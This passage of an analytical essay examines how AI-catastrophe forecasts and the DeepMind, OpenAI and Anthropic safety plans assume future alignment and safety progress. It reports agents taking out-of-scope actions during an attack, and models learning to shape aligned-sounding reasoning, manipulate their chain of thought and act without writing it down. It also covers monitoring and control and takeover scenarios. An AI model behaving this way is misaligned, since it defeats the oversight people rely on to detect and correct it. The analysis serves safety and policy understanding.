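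Premises 4 and 5 also include expected effort, of a more political kind. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, and thought the world might respond to them adequately. Under premise 5, he allowed for the possibility that the world "gets its act together" even after a trillion dollars of damage. To estimate the risk without any of this effort, an analyst would have to raise the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5. Raising them to 80%, 80% and 60% respectively gives 19%, nearly four times the original estimate. Those replacements are made up, but they show how modest allowances for human effort compound when they are included in separate factors.

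The allowances are harder to see in a shorter argument. Carlsmith's appendix compresses the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reaches about 5%. The final 20% combines the chances that people ignore the warnings, that they fail to contain the damage, and that the result is catastrophic, so a reader who saw only this version would have little idea how much political response the estimate assumes.

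These figures are imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but his note gives only the new total. Doubling his probability for either premise 3 or premise 5 would produce roughly that figure, so readers can't tell from the update whether he had become less hopeful about alignment.

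### The race between alignment and capability

Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, objected instead that this kind of model has no dates in it. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise, and catastrophe follows only if every premise holds. Froolow compared this to watching a single hurdler and asking whether he finishes. In the real world there are other runners, and what matters is who finishes first. If researchers solve alignment in 2050, an AI system that would have seized power in 2055 will no longer do so.

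Froolow's amended model simulates which of three outcomes comes first: out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or any other catastrophe, including a pandemic or the deliberate use of AI for mass killing. Out-of-control AI occurs only if each of Carlsmith's steps does. Each step has a probability and takes a number of years, and Froolow drew most of these inputs from a 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk. The model keeps the probabilities at their averages, picks the timings at random from the survey answers, and repeats the simulation thousands of times.

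If AI arrives before 2070, the risk from out-of-control AI is 9.8% in the version without dates and 6.7% in the race version, about a third lower. However, part of that difference shifted to other catastrophes rather than to good outcomes.

The reduction comes from the spread of opinion about dates. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, and in the simulation alignment sometimes comes first. An analyst who compares only the medians will miss these cases. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work.

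This improves on a single percentage because a reader can see when the forecaster expects alignment to arrive and try a later date. But the model leaves out what would produce alignment and simply has it arrive after a certain number of years. Froolow concedes that money or expertise might be the real constraint, and that the model handles badly the question of whether governments will speed up or cut funding for alignment research. A reader can use the model to test the effect of alignment coming ten years late, but not of half the researchers leaving.

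It also treats alignment as something that people solve once, after which the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. Froolow thought in hindsight that this was too strict, since people might settle for a partial solution that brought the risk down to a known and tolerable level. Leaving out partial solutions makes the modelled risk too high. However, assuming that alignment stays solved makes the modelled risk too low, because required safety rises with capability and a method that works for one generation of models may fail on the next. Nobody knows which error is larger. In an exploratory version, Froolow also counted it as success if researchers found a reliable test for misalignment before anyone exposed the systems to high-risk situations, which moved much more of the probability towards safe outcomes.

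I would not treat 6.7% as a corrected version of Carlsmith's estimate, for a further reason.

Carlsmith's third premise already allows for safety progress made before the systems arrive, and Froolow's survey respondents may have allowed for it in their probabilities too. A model that also lets alignment be solved before the systems arrive could count the same progress twice. Froolow tried to prevent this by separating alignment that turns out to be trivially easy from alignment that takes years of work, but admitted that some survey questions were ambiguous, so respondents may have made this distinction differently.

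The point about dates holds even without a simulation. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 is an average of 60% if APS systems arrive early and 20% if they arrive late, with each equally likely. An analyst then learns that the systems will certainly arrive early. Premise 1 rises to 100%, and if nothing else changes, the risk becomes 7.9%. But early arrival also removes the decades of research that kept premise 3 low, so premise 3 rises to 60% and the risk to 11.9%.

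Analysts have had reason to shorten their timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had expected even slower progress. Anyone who shortens their timeline in response should check whether their hopes for alignment depended on the longer one.

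### Forecasts that set the response aside

The nearest thing to a frozen baseline among well-known AI forecasts is a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity.
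- A training method that rewards a model according to human feedback and other measures, across many kinds of task, is enough to produce a system that can do frontier science by itself.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only "the most basic and obvious actions" against a takeover.

She finds the assumption about training plausible. She says she adopts the other two "not because I believe they are true" but because they give a clear starting point. In her experience, conversations about takeover tend to turn into arguments about how people would react to warning signs. She wanted to describe the danger that would exist if no one made a special effort to prevent it, and so establish what safety work has to accomplish.

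Cotra's "more likely than not" is a conditional estimate, so quoting it as her forecast would be a mistake. The condition excludes most of the response that Carlsmith counts on. The scenario is also harsher than the future Cotra thought most likely, because powerful AI arrives soon and transforms science within a few years, which leaves less time to develop safer training.

Cotra's baseline still includes a lot of safety work. The imaginary company in her essay does enough to stop its model from making prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code. Cotra thinks firms have to fix such faults because they would block sales. She freezes only the special vigilance about takeover. This suits her purpose better than a baseline that also removed commercially motivated safety work, because it isolates the work that customers may never ask for.

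*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the same website, uses a similar condition. It argues that disaster is likely if today's development methods lead directly to sufficiently powerful systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures. A condition about today's methods is easier to check than a guess about the methods of 2050, though readers need to note when the essay was written.

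### Surveys that leave the response to the respondent

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He is unusually clear that his estimates already allow for people responding to the risks, and that he would expect more danger if the world carried on as usual.

Surveys rarely provide that explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

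The question includes no deadline and no instructions on what safety work to assume. One researcher might answer 5% because they expect AI to remain weak. Another might give the same answer because they expect very powerful AI but also much successful safety research. The survey doesn't distinguish between them, although only the second would have reason to raise their estimate if safety budgets were cut. Collecting more answers doesn't solve this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the resulting 10% is no easier to separate into the danger of AI and the safety work expected to reduce it.

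A change of wording might help. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for the audience at a Harvard event, adding the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which seems to tell respondents to leave out attempts to stop the technology. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The added word alone may not explain the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. To measure the effect of the word, a survey would have to randomly assign the two versions to people from the same group.

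The response that researchers want can also differ from the one they expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who wants a slowdown can reasonably give a low probability of catastrophe if they expect the slowdown to happen, but should give a higher probability if they think it won't.

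The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated existential risks, did set a deadline of 2100. An unconditional forecast of extinction by that year has to account for everything people do before then, including safety research and new laws. Leaving out those who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction caused by AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Disagreements about safety progress may explain part of that spread, but so may disagreements about capability, and the final probabilities don't show how much each contributed.

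The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows why a reader should check the original question. The panel considered several scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The institute first reported the result as if experts had given that scenario a 23% probability. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. The 23% is therefore a forecast of other experts' opinions about what AI will be able to do, and anyone who uses it in a risk estimate has to supply the safety assumption separately.

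### Scenarios and worldviews

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, presents the response as a choice that leads to one of two endings. In one, the leading company races ahead and humans lose control. In the other, it slows down, puts more effort into alignment and keeps control of its systems. The two endings are more informative than a single probability because they show that the outcome depends on a decision. The hopeful ending still assumes that the extra effort works in the time available, so its plausibility depends on the evidence for that assumption.

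Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. They revised this to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected progress to slow further, leaving aside any speedup from AI doing AI research.

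They treat this exercise as an addition to their existing models for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. It measures how fast AI is progressing, not whether alignment is keeping up. Six more months is a real gain if safety research advances steadily with time, but it helps much less if that research advances mainly when stronger models become available to study or to do the research, because a slower timetable then delays the safety work too.

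In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a forecast without probabilities. In what they consider the median outcome, AI transforms the economy over decades and people remain in control of it. They argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs.

The essay's baseline already includes a great deal of deliberate safety effort across the economy, since controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work in the future it describes. An employer who read the essay as a reason to stop supervising AI systems would be removing part of what makes that future safe.

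Their recent work is more explicit about what remains to be done. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They call society's resilience the most neglected defence, and alignment is only one of the protections they favour. This needn't contradict the 2025 essay, since institutional reform differs from the emergency controls on superintelligence that the essay opposed. Still, a reader who remembers only that no drastic intervention is necessary would badly underestimate how much work they think is needed.

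Averaging forecasts of such different kinds makes little sense. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The table instead compares what each forecast relies on.

| Forecast | Expected response | Where safety enters | Does it change with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Included: research, reactions to warnings, late correction | Mostly premise 3, partly 4 and 5 | Only implicitly, within one number for the period to 2070 |
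| Froolow's amended model | Included, but without a cause | The date on which someone solves alignment | Yes, in a single step |
| Cotra | Everyday safety included, special measures against takeover left out | The assumption of "naive" safety effort | Held at a low level of vigilance |
| Ord | Included, and he says so | His overall judgement of the risk | No separate rate |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Unstated | Each respondent's private reasoning | Unstated, and the question has no deadline |
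| 2022 forecasting tournament | Included, because the forecast is unconditional | Each forecaster's reasoning | Unstated in the final probability |
| LEAP's 2030 scenarios | Not part of the result | Nowhere, since the scenarios concern capability | Not applicable |
| *AI 2027* | Differs between the two endings | Whether a slowdown makes alignment succeed | Yes, through the story |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Included: people and organizations doing the work of control | The claim that control needs no breakthrough | Yes, gradually over decades |

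### Predicting an outcome and sizing a response

Forecasters have good reason to include a response, because a forecast of what will happen should cover what people will probably do. A prediction of next winter's flu deaths, for example, would be wrong if it left out vaccines. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith was right to allow for warning shots, and Cotra's conditional estimate would be a poor prediction if companies took the danger seriously.

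The difficulty arises when the reader is one of the people whose response the forecaster counted on, like the legislator who votes down a law that a low estimate took for granted. A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let *q* be the chance that an adequate response happens, *r*₁ the risk if it does, and *r*₀ the risk if it doesn't. The forecast is then:

risk = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀

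Suppose a forecaster thinks an adequate response is 80% likely, and that it would cut the risk from 17% to 2%. The forecast is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17%, or 5%. A government reads the 5%, decides that the problem is small and drops its plans. If those plans were the response the forecaster expected, the risk is now 17%, although the forecaster made no error.

A forecaster who thinks the response makes no difference, and puts the risk at 5% either way, would give the same overall 5%. The first forecaster thinks responding lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know the difference between *r*₀ and *r*₁, which can't be calculated from the overall probability alone.

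An outcome forecast is still right for people whose choices won't affect the response, such as an insurer setting aside reserves. It can also suit a funder who would add a small grant to work that others will do regardless, if the funder also estimates what the grant would change. Anyone whose own effort is part of the forecast needs an estimate that excludes it.

Removing too much assumed safety progress from a forecast can also do harm as well as waste money. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A forecast of catastrophe covers only the risk that a response would remove, so the harm the response may do has to be judged as well.

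Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by publishing two estimates, one for the future they expect and one for a future without the response under discussion, and saying how likely they think that response is. The second estimate would be most useful to laboratories, because outside forecasters are counting on a good deal of work that only laboratory staff can do.

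## Finding assumed safety progress in laboratories' plans

A laboratory's safety plan usually combines safeguards that already work with safeguards that researchers still have to invent. The second kind is assumed safety progress, and it is easy to overlook because laboratories tend to describe both kinds in the same tone.

If a company writes that it will be able to detect sabotage by its AI systems before those systems can replace its researchers, a reader should ask who will build the detector. It might be a funded team at the company, other companies, a government or the AI systems themselves.

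The detector has to be ready by the time models reach a certain level of capability, so turning that deadline into a date requires a forecast of how fast models will improve. If they improve faster than forecast, a team that is on schedule can still finish too late.

The reader also needs to know which intermediate results would show that the work is on course, such as the detector catching 60% of planted sabotage this year and 90% next year. A test that the company can run only on the finished detector comes too late to show this.

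The last question is what the company would do if the detector is late. If it would hold back its stronger models, it loses money, but if it would go ahead anyway, safety depends on its assumption that the detector will be ready in time. This question matters most, because a plan with a credible way to stop can still be safe even if it is wrong about the other three.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions about capability

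In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan aims to prevent harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It covers systems that perform at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The plan covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products, so it assumes that the present way of building AI will continue. Shah and colleagues add four further assumptions:

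- Nothing fundamental will stop AI at the human level.
- Powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030.
- AI that automates research could set off accelerating progress.
- Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually.

All five assumptions are about capability, and none gives a rate of safety progress. Shah and colleagues try to depend on future research as little as possible. Because AGI might arrive soon, they want an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of measures that developers can add to current training methods at short notice. They accept that these measures will be imperfect, since it is unclear whether methods with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time. They also do not assume that someone will solve alignment, an assumption that Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, later made to limit the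 scope of their study.

Some of the necessary methods don't exist yet. Completely removing a dangerous capability from a model has "so far remained elusive technically". Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model's safeguards, shows how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that relating this difficulty to the overall level of risk needs more research.

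#### What the plan defers

Because Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will grow gradually, they prepare for those that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. They also leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. This is a sensible way to order research, but it's safe only if researchers finish the postponed work before the more powerful capabilities arrive.

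It's hard to say how much time that leaves, because the assumption limits how far capability can jump for a given increase in inputs, not how quickly inputs increase. Shah and colleagues say they don't rely on any limit on progress per year.

Suppose the postponed risks are three increases in scale away, and the research on them takes 24 months. If each increase takes a year, researchers have 36 months and finish a year early. If automated research halves the time for each successive increase, the three take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 in total, and the safety research is three months late. Capability grows in equal steps in both cases, so the plan can fail even when the assumption of gradual growth holds.

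Shah and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice and react to new issues, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work. Their plan doesn't primarily aim to build an AI safety researcher, though they say it could be adapted to that purpose. To close the gap in the example, AI would have to speed up safety research by at least a seventh, so that 24 months of work takes no more than 21. The five assumptions don't include a rate of safety progress like this.

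#### If alignment is late

Besides training models to be aligned, Shah and colleagues want a second line of defence in case alignment comes late. To limit the damage a misaligned model can do, they borrow an approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. This makes the plan less dependent on alignment research, but the monitoring then has to be ready on time. They expect the monitoring to benefit from more capable AI, although a more capable model may also be better at avoiding it.

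Evidence that the work is on schedule is harder to find in this design. Before relying on a set of safeguards against misuse, developers would write a detailed argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and a red team would attack its assumptions. This is a good way to test finished safeguards, but it can't show whether those still in development will be ready by 2030.

### OpenAI's search for methods that scale

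OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the company's principles, one of which is to "seek out safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable". This is a criterion for choosing research, though a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that safety will keep up with capabilities. If a laboratory has two promising methods and expects one to fail as models become more capable, it makes sense to work on the other, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that any method will meet it.

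OpenAI separates evidence from expectation fairly well. It gives examples of capability helping with safety, such as AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws in a model's answers. It believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but adds that this is "not yet proven". It's also cautious about assuming alignment by default, because lessons from earlier models may not carry over to new ones.

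Even if researchers find methods that improve with capability, the methods may not improve fast enough. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of the 100 harmful actions a model attempts each month, so 10 get through. A stronger model might come with a monitor that catches 95%, but if companies use the model so much more that it attempts 300 harmful actions a month, 15 get through. Users would then be worse off even though the monitor meets OpenAI's criterion.

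#### Pachocki on the limits of present methods

OpenAI's chief scientist gave a more worried account in September 2026. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the two main kinds of alignment training now in use and a weakness in each.

In the first, developers reward a model for following a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI system. Pachocki says this can work very well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. He gives the example of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

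The other kind builds on what a model learns from its initial training text, for instance by adding examples of well-behaved AI. It is vulnerable when developers later train the model hard on very difficult goals, because the model can learn to adjust its aligned-sounding thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and that it benefits from work the company had long pursued. But he warns that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. In terms of the accounting rule, he thinks safety is improving but isn't confident that it will reach *T*, the total that stronger models require.

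OpenAI's main way of checking its alignment training shows how a promising method can stop scaling. Reasoning models work through problems in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI reads this text for signs of bad intentions, and tries not to reward or punish what it contains, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki calls this an "appealingly scalable idea", because a model that gets better by reasoning in writing also produces more text to check.

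Yet OpenAI's evaluations now show that it can rely on the method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes that researchers can repair the method or combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Greater capability first made the method possible but is now weakening it, so a few years of improvement are poor grounds for a baseline that assumes the same rate of improvement will continue.

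OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, and that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" if safety falls behind. This is a more serious response than the one in OpenAI's statement of principles, where the company mostly promises to work hard on reducing unacceptable risks and suggests restricting models to trusted users or controlled settings. But Pachocki doesn't specify how much confidence in safety is enough, so outsiders can't tell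 when the company should stop scaling.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise about late safety work and later withdrew it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time required ASL-2 safeguards. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of self-replication ability, would require ASL-3.

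In its scaling policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of stronger models, delaying their release, or both, whenever it could build them before it could provide the safeguards for their level. The company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's interest in such policies.

On paper, the policy has an answer to all four questions. Anthropic would do the work before its models reached the next level, test regularly for warning signs, and stop if it wasn't ready. The weak point was that Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define it before training an ASL-3 model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said ASL-4 might require methods that were "unsolved research problems today".

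Anthropic loosened several parts of this scheme before it gave up the pause. The original policy called for a buffer that would let a model grow about sixfold after a test before reaching a dangerous level. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and dropped the figure. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the previous one, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

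Two months later Anthropic had its first ASL-3 models and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 policy would have required it to define the next level by then. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but together they left the company with less warning of when it would need stronger safeguards and no deadline for defining them.

#### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed the company to develop better classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and other companies had adopted similar policies within months.

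Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so the results were a weak argument for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might not be able to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

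Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure. For AI that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a malicious chief executive could use their systems to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is a list of projects, such as better monitoring of internal development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

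The recommendations are roughly what Anthropic thinks safety requires, and the company's own plan is the part it expects to deliver. Readers looking for assumed progress can examine the difference between the two, which is work that nobody has promised to do. This difference was not visible in the 2023 policy, which implied that Anthropic would either provide everything required or stop.

Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to less if its safeguards are late. It commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The commitment doesn't cover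 the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it has since chosen to delay a model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. So late safety work can still hold up a model, but in most circumstances the company now decides case by case whether it will.

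Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly caused the pace of AI progress to double. It measures that doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace of the past. In July it clarified that it wouldn't count a case where the overall pace stayed the same, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed and AI restored it, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the second test wouldn't be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. That's a fair point if the danger is a runaway acceleration, but the test is a poor measure of how much of the research AI is already doing.

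#### Did the first version assume that safeguards would be ready?

Strictly speaking, the 2023 policy assumed no safety progress. If researchers had failed to produce the next set of safeguards, Anthropic would have stopped building stronger models, and so stopped adding to the amount of safety required. In the policy, Anthropic also warned that some levels might need technical breakthroughs.

In practice, the policy depended on a pause being short or on others pausing too. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help. Anthropic was assuming political progress without stating how fast it would happen or how to check for it, and that progress didn't happen. Anthropic now says that government engagement is not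 "happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, has defended the change. He argues that a long unilateral pause was never a central aim, and that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He wanted to pressure companies to build safeguards, and he thinks that worked for ASL-3, which needed many departments to cooperate.

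He thinks the same pressure failed at the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to secure the company against state attackers by then without something like a pause of several years. Staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He also doubts that Anthropic would have persuaded anyone else to stop by stopping on its own, since it couldn't have proved that the danger was high.

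Critics reply that the promise to pause was the main reason to trust the policy. Some say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them it was binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. They argue that if a company can drop a commitment when it becomes a burden, outsiders should never have counted on it. They also object to treating political will as outside Anthropic's control, because what the company tells the public and governments helps shape it. One critic adds that Amodei and Karnofsky each have a large financial interest in the company.

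The critics are right about what Anthropic led people to expect. In May 2025, the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. His point about feasibility is also strong, but it shows only that a pause would have been long and costly, which doesn't make it unnecessary. Anyone who lowered their estimate of AI risk because of the 2023 promise should have raised that estimate again in February 2026.

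### Does the Frontier Safety Roadmap fix the problem?

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals in place of the old levels. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. *Previous goals* archives the goals that Anthropic has completed or changed, so readers can compare the original targets with the results.

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
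|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved without matching physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete as of 8 July |
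| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

This improves on an undated assumption, because readers can see that the secure environment slipped by four and a half months and that Anthropic moved the people working on it to other security work it considered more urgent. The company also stated in advance how confident it was in many of the goals.

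The red-teaming goal is the best example because it had a test that Anthropic could have failed. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and it set out to build an automated system that would do at least as well. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, and it finished almost three months early. The result is a measurable step that Anthropic chose to fund, though finding holes faster doesn't make a classifier safe.

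The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic planned to check its training data against Claude's constitution, a public document describing the character and principles it wants its models to have. It also planned to test its models' behaviour and try out its methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October, Anthropic reported that it had done much of this but had challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

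That could mean the data were clean. But the goal covered only problems that "Claude itself can detect", so the checker may also have missed the same problems as the model it was checking. Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It still promises to keep the public constitution up to date, but the roadmap no longer has a dated target for alignment, the area where Pachocki is least sure that progress will be fast enough.

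Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. Its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to its internal systems, isn't due until 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, Anthropic could meet that goal on schedule and still finish months after the arrival of the capability it is meant to protect against. The company also expects to be doing systematic alignment audits by early 2027, although it has retired the goal that set a date for them.

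The roadmap turns part of the assumed progress into work with deadlines. But most of its goals are tasks, such as writing a report or building a prototype, and finishing a task doesn't show how far the risk has fallen. Missing a goal also doesn't automatically delay a model. To show whether safety is keeping up, Anthropic would have to state what result each task should produce and what it will hold back if the result falls short.

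| Question | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safety progress does the plan rely on? | Research on postponed risks finishes before those capabilities arrive | Researchers find methods that improve fast enough with capability | The company meets its own goals, and governments and competitors help with the rest |
| Who does the work? | Safety researchers, with AI taking on more of it if progress accelerates | Researchers and, increasingly, an automated AI researcher | Anthropic's staff and AI tools, with industry-wide measures left to collective action |
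| By when? | Before the relevant capability, with AGI plausible by 2030 | Before further scaling becomes unsafe, with no date | Dated goals up to July 2027, but none for alignment |
| What would show that it is on course? | Tests of dangerous capabilities and attacks on finished safeguards | Evaluations of alignment and monitoring, some of which are getting worse | Public grades for each goal, and regular risk reports |
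| What happens if it is late? | Monitoring and restricted access limit what a misaligned model can do | Pachocki says OpenAI will withhold scaling "as needed", without giving a threshold | A promised delay in two situations, and a case-by-case decision in others |

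## Checking plans that rely on AI to do safety research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all plan to have AI systems do some of their safety research, although DeepMind would depend on this mainly if progress accelerates. Using AI this way is the best reason to expect safety to keep pace with capability, because the systems doing the research improve whenever the models do. But a forecaster who counts on it assumes that AI systems will be good at the right kind of research, that people will notice when the results are wrong, and that laboratories will give the work enough computing power.

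### From Superalignment to a researcher "in sight"

OpenAI committed to the idea in 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment. The team had until mid-2027 to work out how to align superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the method to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, make sure it was trustworthy enough, and run it on a huge scale. That AI would then align its successor, and so on.

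Filan asked what would be left for such a system to do, since it would need to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, and anyone who could align it might already have solved the problem. Leike answered that superintelligence brings further difficulties, because people can't follow its work in detail, and that the eventual solution would probably look quite different from today's methods. He also thought the AI researcher wouldn't need long-term goals, since people could give it small, self-contained tasks such as suggesting the next experiment.

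By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, where he made a more confident case in *Alignment is not solved*. He still calls aligning superintelligence unsolved, but argues that people don't have to solve it directly. They only need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He reasons that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could an AI researcher of equal ability, and that people could check its work because alignment research is their own field.

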